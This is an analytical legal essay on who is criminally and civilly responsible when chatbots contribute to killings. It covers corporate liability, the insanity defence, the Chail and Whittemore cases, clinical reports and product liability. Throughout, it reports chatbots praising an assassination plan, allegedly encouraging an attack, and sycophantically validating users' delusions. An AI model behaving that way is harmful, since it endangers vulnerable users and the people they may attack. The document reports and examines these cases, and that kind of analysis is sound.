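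Solicitation is a separate offence. In Florida, a person commits it by commanding, encouraging, hiring or requesting someone else to engage in specific criminal conduct, with the intent that they do it. The offence is complete once the person has made the request, even if the other refuses. On Uthmeier's account, ChatGPT answered Ikner's questions, which looks more like aiding than soliciting. The allegation in *Gavalas* that Gemini encouraged a user to plan a mass-casualty attack is closer to solicitation. If a human had sent those messages intending the user to carry out the attack, prosecutors could charge that person even though no attack followed.

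### Why ChatGPT cannot be the defendant

Criminal statutes apply to persons. Florida's general definition of a person includes corporations, partnerships and other groups, but doesn't mention software. ChatGPT owns nothing and has no legal existence apart from the company that runs it, so a court could not summon it, take its plea or fine it. A court could order OpenAI to delete a model, but the order would restrict OpenAI.

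The state of mind required for a crime is a deeper problem. A model can produce text that reads like a wish for someone to die, and engineers can find internal patterns that track what a user seems to be planning. Whether any of this amounts to intent is a philosophical dispute that no criminal court has had to settle. The legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy argued in *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010) that it could. He treats knowledge as taking in and processing information, and concludes that a system meeting every element of an offence could be guilty of it. Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch, in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), found no decisive conceptual objection to punishing an AI system, but thought the benefits too small to justify the drawbacks. They preferred modest changes to the criminal law for people and wider civil liability.

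Abbott and Sarch seem right on the practical question of whether to punish the AI system itself. Punishing ChatGPT would not deter other software, and it might let the people who built it escape blame. Uthmeier does not propose it either, and said in September that a chatbot cannot be charged but the corporation behind it can.

His comparison is incomplete because no OpenAI employee wrote the messages, so prosecutors have to find fault elsewhere in the company.

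### An employee's guilt

American federal law makes a company guilty of a crime that an employee commits within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The Supreme Court approved this rule in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909). Many states require more to convict a company of a serious offence. The Model Penal Code generally requires that the board or a senior manager authorised the crime or recklessly tolerated it.

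Under either version, prosecutors must first prove that an individual was guilty. In the Florida case, they would have to show that before 17 April 2025 an employee knew what Ikner was planning, intended him to succeed, and did something to help. No public evidence suggests this. According to WPTV, OpenAI says it identified the account after learning of the shooting in late April 2025. If that is true, and no employee had read the conversations earlier, a prosecution on this basis would fail.

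A prosecutor would have a better case against an employee who had reviewed the account after a monitoring program flagged it. But failing to report a crime is not usually aiding it, and an employee who misjudged a threat, or worried about the user's privacy, did not intend a massacre. The case would be stronger with evidence that staff recognised the plan and deliberately kept the service available to the user. Even then, *Lauria* only allows jurors to infer intent, and they might well refuse to.

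Prosecutors can sometimes prove wilful blindness, which means deliberately avoiding the facts, instead of actual knowledge, according to a guide to criminal liability and generative AI on the law and policy site Just Security. Failing to read hundreds of millions of conversations is not wilful blindness, but switching off a monitoring program because it kept finding violent plans might be. This would prove only that the company should be treated as knowing about the plans. Prosecutors would still have to prove the specific intent that, according to the same guide, accomplice offences typically require.

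The Supreme Court took a similar view of online services in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a civil case. The family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack argued that social media companies had aided the group by letting it use their platforms. Drawing on the criminal law of aiding and abetting, the court required conscious and culpable participation in the wrong, and found that the companies had merely failed to stop it. ChatGPT is less passive than a platform that hosts other people's posts, because it composes an answer for each user. This might help prosecutors show that OpenAI's product assisted Ikner, but it wouldn't show that any person intended to assist him.

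A criminal law professor argues in Daily Journal's *Who's guilty when AI helps kill* that developers would have a defence like Lauria's, because they build the system for lawful purposes and have no stake in anyone's crime, however foreseeable the occasional tragedy may be.

### Knowledge spread across the company

Suppose one team at a chatbot's maker knows that some users discuss attacks, another knows that the safeguards weaken in long conversations, and an executive knows that the company shortened its safety testing. Perhaps none of them knows enough to be guilty. Under the doctrine of collective knowledge, a court combines what the employees know and attributes all of it to the company.

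The leading case is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). A customer repeatedly used several cheques at once to withdraw large sums in cash, and the bank did not file the reports that federal law required. A federal appeals court approved a jury instruction that the bank knew whatever its employees collectively knew. Otherwise, the court reasoned, a company could avoid liability by dividing its work so that nobody saw the whole.

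This doctrine helps less than it seems to. The bank's employees knew the facts of the particular transactions, but the employees in the example know only about a general danger, so even their combined knowledge does not include Ikner's plan for an attack. The doctrine also concerns knowledge, and it makes little sense to add up several innocent purposes and call the result an intention to kill.

Massachusetts's highest court refused to extend the idea to manslaughter in *Commonwealth v. Life Care Centers of America* (2010). A nursing home resident had died after she left the building in her wheelchair and fell down the front steps. Staff had failed to make sure she wore a device that would have set off an alarm. Prosecutors wanted to prove the company was reckless by combining the acts and knowledge of several employees, but the court held that at least one employee had to be individually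 guilty. Florida courts need not follow that decision, but a company charged there would certainly rely on it.

The subpoenas suggest that Uthmeier's investigators are interested in how OpenAI was organised. The investigators asked for its policies and training materials on threats of harm and on reporting crimes, from March 2024 to April 2026, with the date of every change. They also asked for charts of its managers on three dates, the last being the day of the shooting, and for a list of everyone working on ChatGPT. Uthmeier would use this material to decide about charges, according to Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026). Such records could show who was responsible for a weak policy, but they are unlikely to show that anyone intended a murder.

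### Reckless or negligent homicide by a company

A manslaughter charge avoids the problem of intent. In Florida, manslaughter includes killing by culpable negligence, which is much worse than ordinary carelessness. The accused must have shown a reckless disregard for human life by consciously following a course of conduct that they knew, or reasonably should have known, was likely to cause death or great bodily injury. Prosecutors could therefore rely on decisions made long before Ikner's conversations.

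American prosecutors have occasionally brought homicide charges against companies. Indiana tried Ford for reckless homicide after three teenagers died in a Pinto whose fuel tank caught fire in a collision. The relevant law had taken effect only 41 days before the crash, so the case was largely about whether Ford had recklessly failed to warn or repair in that time. The jury acquitted the company in 1980. Florida charged SabreTech, an aircraft maintenance company, with murder and manslaughter over the 110 deaths in the 1996 ValuJet crash, but dropped those charges in a deal over the handling of hazardous waste. Pacific Gas and Electric, a California utility, pleaded guilty in 2020 to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over a wildfire that its equipment started.

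As in the Ford trial, the dates matter. OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update and made its August 2025 admission about long conversations after the shooting, so neither proves what the company knew on 17 April. Prosecutors would need earlier documents, such as test results showing that ChatGPT helped people who were evidently planning violence, and evidence that managers with the power to fix the problem saw the results and did nothing. For a death after August 2025, they could also use OpenAI's public statements.

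They would also have to decide what "likely" means for a product with hundreds of millions of users. The chance that any one conversation precedes a killing is tiny, but with so many users, one of them will almost certainly kill someone. If that were enough, the makers of cars, knives and telephones would constantly risk prosecution. A sensible court would ask whether ChatGPT was likely to cause death in conversations with particular warning signs, and whether OpenAI knew that it handled those conversations badly.

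Causation may be even harder to establish. No one set the Pinto fire deliberately, whereas here an adult allegedly chose to shoot people, and the law usually treats a deliberate crime as a superseding cause. There are exceptions. In 2024 Michigan juries convicted James and Jennifer Crumbley of involuntary manslaughter after their teenage son shot four students dead, because his attack was a foreseeable result of their gross negligence. But they had given him access to the gun, and they had specific reason to worry about him that day, because his school had shown them a violent drawing he had made on the morning before the attack.

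OpenAI's point that the information was public is strongest on causation. If Ikner could have found the same answers with a search engine in minutes, prosecutors may be unable to prove that anyone died because of ChatGPT. They would have a better argument if the chatbot had given him confidence or a plan that he lacked, which is why encouragement matters even in a prosecution for negligence. In *Commonwealth v. Carter*, the court found that a single instruction caused Roy's death, but Roy had already abandoned his suicide attempt when Carter gave it.

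### How English law differs

English law has general offences of encouraging or assisting crime, which apply even if no crime follows. Section 44 of the Serious Crime Act 2007 requires the accused to intend to encourage or assist an offence, and foreseeing that result is not enough by itself. Section 45 requires a belief that the offence will be committed and that the accused's act will encourage or assist it. Section 46 covers someone who believes that one or more of several offences will be committed, without knowing which.

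Section 46 comes closest to covering a chatbot's maker. Read literally, it could apply to an executive who believes that, among so many users, somebody will commit a serious assault with the product's help, even if she knows of no particular user who will. But she must believe that the assault will happen, not just that it might, and prosecutors must also prove her state of mind about whether the user would act with the required fault. The Act gives her a defence if she behaved reasonably in the circumstances. Releasing a useful product with serious safeguards ought to qualify, but releasing it after learning that it regularly coached would-be attackers might not. Working in San Francisco would not protect her if she believed that the crime might take place in England.

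To convict the company of such an offence, prosecutors traditionally had to show that its "directing mind and will", usually a director, was guilty. This made large companies very hard to convict. The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 lets them rely on the guilt of any senior manager acting within the scope of their authority, but only for economic crimes. The Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in 2025, extends this rule to all offences. The rule doesn't let prosecutors combine the partial knowledge of several managers, so they would still need one manager who personally held the belief that section 45 or 46 requires.

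The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 allows prosecutors to look at the organisation as a whole. A company is guilty if the way it managed its activities caused a death and was a gross breach of a duty of care it owed to the person who died. Senior management must have played a substantial part in the breach, but no individual has to be guilty. Prosecutors could use test results, ignored warnings and missing procedures to show that, before the death, management fell far below what could reasonably be expected. They would face the same difficulty as in Florida, because English courts are reluctant to say that one person caused another's free and deliberate act. They would also have to show that the company owed a duty to strangers whom its user might attack.

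### Should legislatures create a new offence?

Uthmeier has proposed a Florida law to punish companies that own, control or distribute an AI system that takes part in a crime, including those with "practical control" over its design, training, deployment or safety settings, according to CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*. Penalties could include heavy fines, payments to victims, a court-appointed monitor and suspension of business in the state. Existing fines are small for a company of OpenAI's size. The basic maximum fine for manslaughter in Florida is $10,000, although a court can instead impose double the offender's gain or the victim's loss.

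His office has not said what a company would have to know or intend to be guilty, which is the hardest part of defining the offence. Requiring intent would add little to the present law, while requiring no fault would make a company guilty even if it had taken every reasonable precaution against a determined user. Florida's legislature is not due to consider a bill before March 2027 unless someone calls a special session.

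Mihailis Diamantis, a scholar of corporate crime, offers a more developed proposal in *Employed Algorithms* (2023). He would treat an algorithm as a company's employee when the company substantially controls it and substantially benefits from it. The company would then answer for the algorithm's harmful conduct as it does for a human worker's, so it could not escape liability merely by replacing people with software. But an employer is not guilty of murder unless the employee is, so a court would still need some way to decide what ChatGPT intended. In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose judging AI systems by objective standards of behaviour and holding the people and companies that use them responsible for meeting those standards. That approach works well for negligence, but it is much harder to justify for a murder conviction,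 where the stigma depends on what the offender meant.

Another possible model is the British offence of failing to prevent bribery, which Parliament later copied for fraud. A company is guilty if someone associated with it commits the crime for its benefit, unless it had proper procedures to prevent the crime. The offence would need to be adapted for chatbots, because users are not the company's associates and don't attack people for its benefit. Its advantage is that the court would judge the company's safeguards, which it can examine, rather than the model's state of mind.

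The professor writing in Daily Journal agrees that the task falls mainly to regulators but thinks regulation alone is insufficient when AI can help a killer so capably. This view has some merit. A public trial condemns wrongdoing in a way that damages do not, and a family cannot end it with a private settlement like those reached in the suits against Character.AI. Prosecutors can also investigate when victims lack the money or will for years of litigation.

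There are serious reasons for restraint, though. A company cannot go to prison, so shareholders and employees who did nothing wrong bear much of the punishment. A vague offence would encourage makers to refuse harmless questions about history, medicine or crime fiction, and to report many more private conversations to the police. Perhaps worse, if a company's guilt depends on knowing about a risk, its lawyers will advise staff not to write dangers down or run the tests that makers use to discover failed safeguards.

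This last danger depends on how legislators draft the offence. A company would have little reason to avoid looking for problems if the offence punished it for hiding a dangerous test result, or for continuing to serve a user after staff had recognised a specific plan to kill. Such an offence would not cover the Florida State University shooting unless the subpoenaed records show that someone at OpenAI had noticed Ikner before he allegedly opened fire.

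## Can a user whose delusions a chatbot reinforced plead insanity?

Prosecutors can charge the user whether or not the chatbot's maker is held responsible. Some of the people in these cases were seriously ill when they acted, and some had spent weeks discussing their delusions with a chatbot that agreed with them. Psychiatrists have begun to use the term "AI-associated psychosis", which is not a recognised diagnosis, for delusions or other psychotic symptoms that appear or worsen alongside heavy chatbot use.

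A user whose delusions a chatbot reinforced may be able to plead insanity. The insanity defence excuses an accused whose mental disorder prevented them from understanding the act or knowing it was wrong. Some places also excuse an accused whose disorder left them unable to control the act. The chatbot's encouragement is not itself a defence, but the conversations matter as evidence of how ill the accused was and what they believed at the time.

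The insanity defence seldom succeeds. A 1991 study of eight American states found that defendants raised it in about 1% of felony cases and won about a quarter of those. Becker (2026) reports in *Insanity defenses rarely work. Lindsay Clancy's case may be different* that it is still notoriously hard to win, but that Massachusetts law could give a defendant a better chance. In Massachusetts, once there is some evidence of insanity, the prosecutor must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the accused was sane, whereas most states require the accused to prove insanity.

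### The tests applied to one example

Suppose a man named Paul becomes psychotic while talking to a chatbot for months about his neighbour. He falsely believes that the neighbour is spying on him, and the chatbot tells him that his suspicions make sense. Paul waits until the street is empty and kills the neighbour to stop the spying. The next day, a stranger reaches into a bag for his keys. Paul believes that the man is about to shoot him and kills him too.

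The oldest test still in use comes from the case of Daniel M'Naghten, who killed the prime minister's private secretary in 1843 because he believed the governing party was persecuting him. After a jury acquitted him, the House of Lords asked the judges to explain the law. Their answers, the M'Naghten rules, apply in England and, with variations, in roughly half the American states. The accused must have had a "defect of reason" from a "disease of the mind", so that he did not know the nature and quality of his act or did not know it was wrong. Someone who thinks he is shooting at a statue does not know the nature of his act. Paul knew he was killing people, so he has to show that he did not know it was wrong.

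The judges also considered delusions much like Paul's, and said that the law should treat the accused as if the delusion were true. A man who kills in self-defence because he believes his victim is about to kill him would go unpunished, but a man who kills in revenge for an imaginary injury to his reputation and fortune would be guilty, because a real injury would be no excuse. On this reasoning Paul has a defence for the stranger's death but not for the neighbour's, because actual spying would not justify killing.

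Most modern courts ask whether the accused knew that the act was wrong, which gives Paul a slightly better chance of acquittal. If he thought that killing the spy was his moral duty, some American states would let a jury acquit him even though he knew it was illegal. English courts would not, because the Court of Appeal held in *R v Keal* (2022) that the accused must prove both that he did not know the act was against the law and that he did not know ordinary people would think it wrong.

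The Model Penal Code's test is more generous. It excuses a person who, because of a mental disease or defect, lacked "substantial capacity" either to appreciate the wrongfulness of the conduct or to conform to the law. The incapacity does not have to be total, and being unable to control oneself is enough. Paul's lawyers could concede that he knew killing the neighbour was a crime and argue that the delusion left him unable to stop himself. The prosecutor would answer that Paul showed self-control by waiting until the street was empty, and a jury could reasonably accept either argument.

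Federal courts were using a similar test in 1982, when a jury acquitted John Hinckley, who had shot President Reagan. Two years later Congress removed the part about self-control. The accused must now prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that a severe mental disease or defect made him unable to appreciate the nature and quality or the wrongfulness of his acts. A federal jury would probably convict Paul of murdering the neighbour, but might still acquit him over the stranger.

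Kansas is harsher than any of these, because mental illness helps the accused at trial only if it shows that he lacked the intent the crime requires. The US Supreme Court upheld this rule in *Kahler v. Kansas* (2020), so states have no constitutional duty to offer a traditional insanity defence, although Appelbaum's *Settled Insanity* (2022) notes that 46 of them and the federal courts still do. Justice Breyer's dissent compared two killers. One believes his victim is a dog, so he does not intend to kill a person and Kansas must acquit him. The other believes a dog has ordered him to kill a person, and he is guilty. Paul intended to kill a person both times, so Kansas would convict him of both murders. The state has a lesser offence for people who kill in an honest but unreasonable belief that they are defending themselves. But its Supreme Court held in 2017 that this belief cannot rest on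 a psychotic delusion, so Paul's illness would count only at sentencing.

England has a partial defence to murder called diminished responsibility. The accused must prove that he had an abnormality of mental functioning that arose from a recognised medical condition and helps to explain the killing. It must also have substantially impaired his ability to understand what he was doing, form a rational judgment or control himself. If he succeeds, he is guilty of manslaughter instead of murder, and the judge can choose a sentence ranging from a hospital order to life imprisonment. This is Paul's best defence for killing the neighbour, because he could have known that the killing was a crime and still have been unable to think rationally about it. But doctors would have to diagnose an established illness, such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, because the label "AI-associated psychosis" would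 not be enough.

All these defences require a mental disorder. A sycophantic chatbot might persuade a sane man that his neighbour was a spy or that a stranger meant to shoot him, but a mistaken belief alone would not make him insane. If he attacked the stranger, he could argue ordinary self-defence. Most American states require a belief in danger to be reasonable, and a jury is unlikely to think it reasonable to kill someone because of what a chatbot said. In England the belief only has to be genuine, though the force must be reasonable in the circumstances as he believed them to be.

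### R v Chail

Jaswant Singh Chail broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow on Christmas Day 2021. He did not plead insanity, although the judge found that he had been psychotic at the time. The judge heard six days of psychiatric evidence before sentencing him. His remarks, *Rex -and- Jaswant Singh Chail* (Hilliard, 2023), set out what the chatbot wrote, what Chail believed and how much difference it made.

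Chail was 19. He told a psychiatrist that during a visit to Amritsar in 2018 he had become angry about the 1919 massacre there, in which British-led troops shot hundreds of unarmed Indians. Early in 2021 he decided to avenge it by killing the Queen. He applied to join the armed forces and the Ministry of Defence Police, partly to get closer to the royal family. In September he researched where they would spend Christmas, and on 9 November he bought the crossbow. He joined Replika, a companion chatbot app, on 2 December, so he already had a plan and a weapon when he created the character he called Sarai.

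Chail and the chatbot exchanged more than 5,000 messages, according to the BBC's *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen*. When he wrote that his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, the chatbot replied that this was "very wise" and that he was well trained. He asked whether it thought he was mad or delusional, and it said no. On 22 December it reassured him about acting earlier than planned, and on Christmas Eve it agreed that they would be united in death.

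But the chatbot also told Chail that it wanted to prevent his death and that his purpose was to live. On 18 December, when he asked whether it loved him only because of its programming, it described itself as "a robot through and through". The next day it told him that their love was real.

Chail reached the private part of the castle grounds wearing a metal mask. He had begun to identify as a Sith, a villain from *Star Wars*. When a police officer approached, he said that he was there to kill the Queen and surrendered. Two months later, he told detectives that while hiding he had remembered the chatbot telling him that his purpose was to live, and had decided to come out. Hilliard accepted this. If he was right, the chatbot both encouraged the attack and helped to end it. Chail wanted to die as an assassin but also to be with Sarai, and a model that goes along with whatever its user wants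 can easily encourage both wishes.

Three psychiatrists gave evidence, and they disagreed about whether he had been psychotic at all:

- Dr Hafferty, who first treated Chail at Broadmoor, a high-security psychiatric hospital, said that he had gradually lost contact with reality. He thought that psychosis and depression had critically impaired Chail's judgment and self-control.
- Dr Brown, who took over his care, also diagnosed a first episode of psychosis. He thought that Chail's ability to make rational choices had suffered but had not gone. In his view, a lonely and suicidal young man was particularly vulnerable to the chatbot's encouragement.
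- Professor Blackwood, whom the prosecution instructed, interviewed Chail for four hours and found no psychosis. He thought that the voices and figures Chail described were fantasies under his own control, and that he knew he was talking to software. He still accepted that the chatbot might have strengthened Chail's intentions.

The two sides interpreted the same messages differently. Blackwood thought the question about programming showed that Chail could tell fantasy from reality. Hafferty answered that Chail tested reality and then refused to accept the result, because he kept insisting that he and Sarai would meet after death. Hilliard found Hafferty's point persuasive.

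Hilliard concluded that Chail had begun to lose touch with reality in September at the earliest and was psychotic by Christmas Day. Chail's belief that he was communicating with an angel through the chatbot was a delusion. But he had thought of killing the Queen before he became ill, and his psychosis developed around that idea. Hilliard therefore held that Chail's responsibility was still significant. He did not find that the chatbot had caused the plan or the illness.

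Chail had pleaded guilty to attempting to injure or alarm the Sovereign, having an offensive weapon and making threats to kill. Hilliard reduced each sentence by about a sixth for mental disorder and then by a third for the guilty pleas, and reduced the total further to make it fair. The final sentence was nine years in custody and five more on licence (supervised release). Hilliard made a hybrid order, under which Chail would stay at Broadmoor until he had received the treatment he needed and then move to prison. He rejected an ordinary hospital order, which would have replaced punishment with treatment.

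Because Chail pleaded guilty, the court never had to decide whether he was legally insane. An insanity plea would have faced serious difficulties, because he knew that he was trying to kill a person, hid his preparations, and told the police that he had changed his mind because he knew that what he was doing was wrong. In the opinions that Hilliard summarised, no psychiatrist claimed that Chail did not know it was a crime. He could not plead diminished responsibility, because he had killed no one.

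### Whittemore and later prosecutions

In February 2025 Samuel Whittemore, a 34-year-old from Maine, killed his wife, Margaux, and attacked his mother. That October Justice Michaela Murphy found him not criminally responsible. Bangor Daily News (2025) reports that he had been using ChatGPT for up to 14 hours a day and talking to it as a companion. A psychologist for the defence testified that Whittemore thought robots were taking over the world and that his wife had become part machine.

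An insanity defence in Maine requires the accused to prove, by a preponderance of the evidence, that he lacked "substantial capacity to appreciate the wrongfulness" of his conduct, according to Daily Bulldog's report on another killing. The judge in that case called the accused's jealousy "clearly irrational" but did not believe he was psychotic, and rejected the defence. Whittemore had much stronger evidence. The state's own forensic psychologist diagnosed him with bipolar disorder and said he was manic and delusional when he attacked. He had no earlier psychiatric diagnosis, and she thought work stress and his use of ChatGPT had together pushed him towards instability.

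This is the clearest recent case in which evidence of chatbot use accompanied a successful insanity defence, but the defence succeeded because of the bipolar disorder. He told the psychologist that ChatGPT had called him smart and special. Nothing in the reported testimony suggests that it encouraged him to hurt anyone or gave him the idea about his wife.

Maine's *MRS Title 15, §103* requires a court to commit a person in Whittemore's position to the custody of the state's health commissioner for care and treatment. He will stay in a psychiatric hospital until a judge agrees that he is no longer dangerous. His wife's family wanted him to go to prison.

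Stein-Erik Soelberg killed himself after killing his mother, so no criminal court will decide whether he was sane. The issue could arise in Phoenix Ikner's trial over the Florida State University shooting if his lawyers plead insanity. Florida uses the M'Naghten test and requires clear and convincing evidence of insanity. Chat records can hurt an insanity defence as well as help it. If Ikner did ask ChatGPT shortly before the shooting how the state punishes school shooters, as Perry reported, prosecutors could use the question to show that he knew the attack was a crime.

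### The clinical evidence

When the psychologist in Whittemore's case testified, psychiatric journals had published very little about chatbots and delusions. Two months later, *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) described a 26-year-old woman who twice developed delusions that needed hospital treatment. She believed that ChatGPT was testing her and that she could communicate with her dead brother. The chat log showed ChatGPT reinforcing these beliefs. But she also had depression, took a stimulant for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and had slept badly before both episodes. Stimulants and lack of sleep can each contribute to psychosis, so it is hard to tell how much the conversations contributed.

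Drug use complicates other reports. *Machine Madness* (2025) describes a patient who often used AI at work and had a substance-induced psychosis. In another case, a man in his thirties had been drinking and had taken psilocybin, ketamine and cocaine before ChatGPT affirmed what he believed was a spiritual awakening.

A Danish case from 2025 is stronger evidence. A student in his twenties, with no personal or family history of mental illness and no drug use, uploaded about 200 pages of his diary to ChatGPT and asked for a psychological assessment. Over the next four weeks he came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement that could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market. ChatGPT validated the belief and urged him to keep it from people who would not understand. His family noticed a change about eight weeks before he entered hospital, where he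 kept using ChatGPT and it still told him that his ideas were real. Seven months after leaving, he was well and working full-time.

His psychiatrist later read the whole log and agreed with him that the illness would not have happened without ChatGPT. The order of events supports that view, because his intensive use seems to have come before the first signs of mania. But he was also finishing his thesis while both parents and another relative were seriously ill, and many people have their first manic episode in their twenties without using a chatbot. He contacted a journalist about ChatGPT's role only about six months later, after reading an article on similar American cases. A single case cannot establish whether he would have become ill without the conversations.

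Larger counts exist, but they are weaker evidence about whether chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. Danish researchers searched the records of about 54,000 psychiatric patients and found 38 whose chatbot use might have harmed them, most often by worsening delusions. This is probably an undercount, since doctors do not routinely ask about chatbots or record the answers, and everyone in the study was already a patient. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 560,000 people. But psychotic disorders are common enough that any product with so many users will have many who are ill, whether or not it makes them worse.

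404 Media reports that researchers simulated a user with signs of delusion and compared the replies of five models. Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro gave the riskiest replies, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 gave the safest. The safer models became more cautious as the conversations went on, so the weakening of safeguards that OpenAI admitted to in 2025 is not inevitable. The experiment did not test whether the models' replies make people ill, and newer models have since replaced all five.

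This evidence makes it plausible that a chatbot can deepen a delusion, and possible that it sometimes starts one, but provides no reliable estimate of how often either happens. This uncertainty is a serious problem for a family trying to prove causation in a civil case. It matters less to an accused who pleads insanity, because he has to prove his illness but not its cause. The cause does matter if a prosecutor argues that he brought the illness on himself.

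### Is heavy chatbot use like intoxication?

American law does not allow an insanity defence for the immediate effects of alcohol or drugs that a person chose to take. The usual reason is that drinkers and drug users know, or should know, that they may lose their judgment. A prosecutor could make a similar argument against a man who stayed up for a week talking to a chatbot after his family had begged him to stop.

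The comparison with intoxication is weak for most users. The Model Penal Code defines intoxication as a disturbance caused by introducing substances into the body, and a conversation is not a substance. An ordinary user, such as someone getting help with homework, also does not expect a chatbot to make him psychotic. Prosecutors would have a better moral argument against someone who had already had one such episode, received clear medical advice to avoid chatbots, and gone back to them. Even then, legislatures in many states would have to change the law before that history could defeat an otherwise valid insanity defence.

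Involuntary intoxication is a closer match. It can be a complete defence, and some states extend it to people who took something without knowing that it could affect their mind. In *People v. Low*, a Colorado case from 1987, a man ate about 120 cough drops in a day and assaulted a friend he had accused of being the devil. The packet didn't warn of psychotic side effects, and he had used the drops before without having any such effects. The state's Supreme Court held that his defence was involuntary intoxication, not insanity. Like cough drops, a chatbot is a familiar, legal product that most people use without harm. But Colorado's statute, like the Model Penal Code, refers to substances that enter the body, so a user's lawyer would be arguing by analogy. The argument would also become weaker once makers clearly warned users about delusions.

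The most useful precedents concern what American courts call settled insanity, a mental disorder that alcohol or drugs helped cause and that continues after the intoxication has passed. According to Appelbaum, at least 29 states and the District of Columbia accept it as a basis for the insanity defence. Only Colorado has explicitly rejected it.

His main example is Aldo Dunphe, a heavy cannabis user who killed another patient on a Massachusetts psychiatric ward in 2013. The defence expert diagnosed paranoid schizophrenia, while the prosecution's expert blamed cannabis withdrawal. The jury convicted Dunphe of murder. In 2020 the state's highest court set the conviction aside, because the judge's instructions might have led jurors to think that any illness resulting from drug use ruled out insanity. The court wrote that "if a defendant has a mental disease or defect, its origins are irrelevant".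 It gave lead poisoning and childhood accidents as other possible causes. On that reasoning, it should not matter whether a chatbot caused the illness.

Not every court allows an insanity defence based on drug-induced psychosis. Oregon's Court of Appeals refused it to a man whose psychosis lasted only while he was under the influence of methamphetamine, according to *Methamphetamine-Associated Psychosis and Criminal Responsibility* (2025). The court required a chronic impairment that continued independently of the drug. Hawaii's Supreme Court, by contrast, ruled that a man who had last used methamphetamine several days before an assault could present evidence of its long-term effects.

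If a court applied the Oregon approach to chatbots, it would have to ask whether the delusion continued after the user stopped using the chatbot. That is a strange test for a belief, because methamphetamine leaves the body at a measurable rate, but a man who has learned from a chatbot that his wife is a machine does not stop believing it when the conversation ends. Delusions can also fade quickly for reasons unrelated to the chatbot, such as sleep or medication. Chail continued to see Sarai for months in hospital, until he began taking antipsychotic drugs, but he had also reported hearing a female voice since childhood.

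Appelbaum argues that courts should focus on the accused's clinical state, because doctors often cannot separate a person's existing vulnerability from the effects of a drug. This approach seems even more sensible for chatbots. The law denies the insanity defence to drunk people because they chose to drink and everybody understands the dangers of drinking, but the dangers of using a chatbot aren't yet so widely understood.

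### Commands from a chatbot

A defendant might say that the chatbot told him to do it. An order does not normally excuse murder, whoever gives it, but some American courts make an exception for people who have a delusion that God commanded the crime. In *People v. Schmidt* (1915), Judge Benjamin Cardozo gave the example of a mother who kills her child because she believes God has ordered the sacrifice. She knows the law forbids it, but Cardozo thought it absurd to say she knows it is wrong. Hans Schmidt himself had claimed to hear such a command, but later said he had made it up. The court upheld his conviction.

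The exception rests on God's supposed authority over right and wrong. A user who obeys a chatbot because he considers it a friend, or because it seems clever, does not usually think it has changed what is right. In *State v. Crenshaw* (1983), a man had killed his wife because he believed she was unfaithful, and he said his religion required it. Washington's Supreme Court kept the exception narrow, holding that following a personal or religious code was not the same as obeying a direct command from God. Someone who kills out of loyalty to a companion chatbot would presumably lose on the same ground.

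A user who worships the chatbot is in a different position. Pierre and colleagues list "deification" among the warning signs of AI-associated psychosis, and Chail said after his arrest that the Replika app might be an angel. If a psychotic user truly believed that God was speaking through the software, a court that accepts Cardozo's reasoning would have little reason to treat him differently from the mother in the example. Chail would still have had difficulty, because he told Dr Brown that his angels encouraged him but never told him to kill the Queen.

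Other jurisdictions either do not recognise the exception or frame the question differently. In *Keal*, a man who had tried to kill three relatives argued that he had felt he had no choice, and the English court held that this was no defence if he knew that the act was wrong. In Kansas, believing that a phone had ordered the killing would not help the accused, just as believing that a dog had ordered it would not help in Breyer's example. Georgia accepts a "delusional compulsion" that "overmastered" the accused's will, according to *Fifth Amendment Protections in Not Guilty by Reason of Insanity Adjudications*. Its courts have traditionally also required that the delusion would justify the act if it were true. Paul's belief that the stranger was about to shoot him would meet this requirement, but a bare command to kill the neighbour would not, because it would not justify the killing even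 if the chatbot had really sent it.

A court could use a transcript to settle whether a chatbot gave an order, but it has no such record of a voice in someone's head. The transcript could not prove that the accused was deluded, because a sane person can read the same words. The defence would still need doctors to explain what the accused believed was speaking to him and why he thought he had to obey.

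## Is a chatbot a product, and what makes it defective?

Whatever a criminal court decides about the user, the people harmed can sue the chatbot's maker, and most who sue claim that the chatbot was a defective product. American courts hold the makers of defective products strictly liable, but have usually refused to do the same to people who provide services or who publish ideas and information in books, films and games. A chatbot has features of products, services and publications. Its maker designs it once and releases it to millions of people, much as a carmaker does. But customers reach it over the internet, often for a monthly fee, as they would a service, and it gives them text, as a book does.

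The reasons for strict liability apply fairly well to chatbots. Courts adopted it in the 1960s because buyers of mass-produced goods cannot inspect them for hidden dangers, while manufacturers can make the goods safer and spread the cost of injuries over all their customers. A ChatGPT user cannot inspect the model either, and OpenAI can spread the cost. By contrast, a lawyer or a plumber does each job for a particular client, and courts ask only whether they took reasonable care. OpenAI can argue that ChatGPT is more like the lawyer because it composes a new answer for each user, but the same model produces all the answers, so a fault in its training can affect every user.

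Whether a chatbot counts as a product matters in California, where the coordinated ChatGPT cases are. In a strict liability case there, the maker may have to prove that the benefits of its design outweigh the risks, whereas in a negligence case the plaintiff has to prove that the maker was careless. California's rules of evidence also bar plaintiffs from using safety features added after an injury to prove negligence, because that might discourage companies from adding them. The state's Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that this rule does not apply to strict liability, so the jury can hear about those features. That could matter a good deal in the ChatGPT cases, because OpenAI has added protections for teenagers since Adam Raine's death.

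OpenAI's court filings call ChatGPT a "software based service". *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (National Law Review, 2026) says that this will decide the matter if the court agrees, but that is true only of the product liability claims. A plaintiff who loses on this point can still sue for ordinary negligence.

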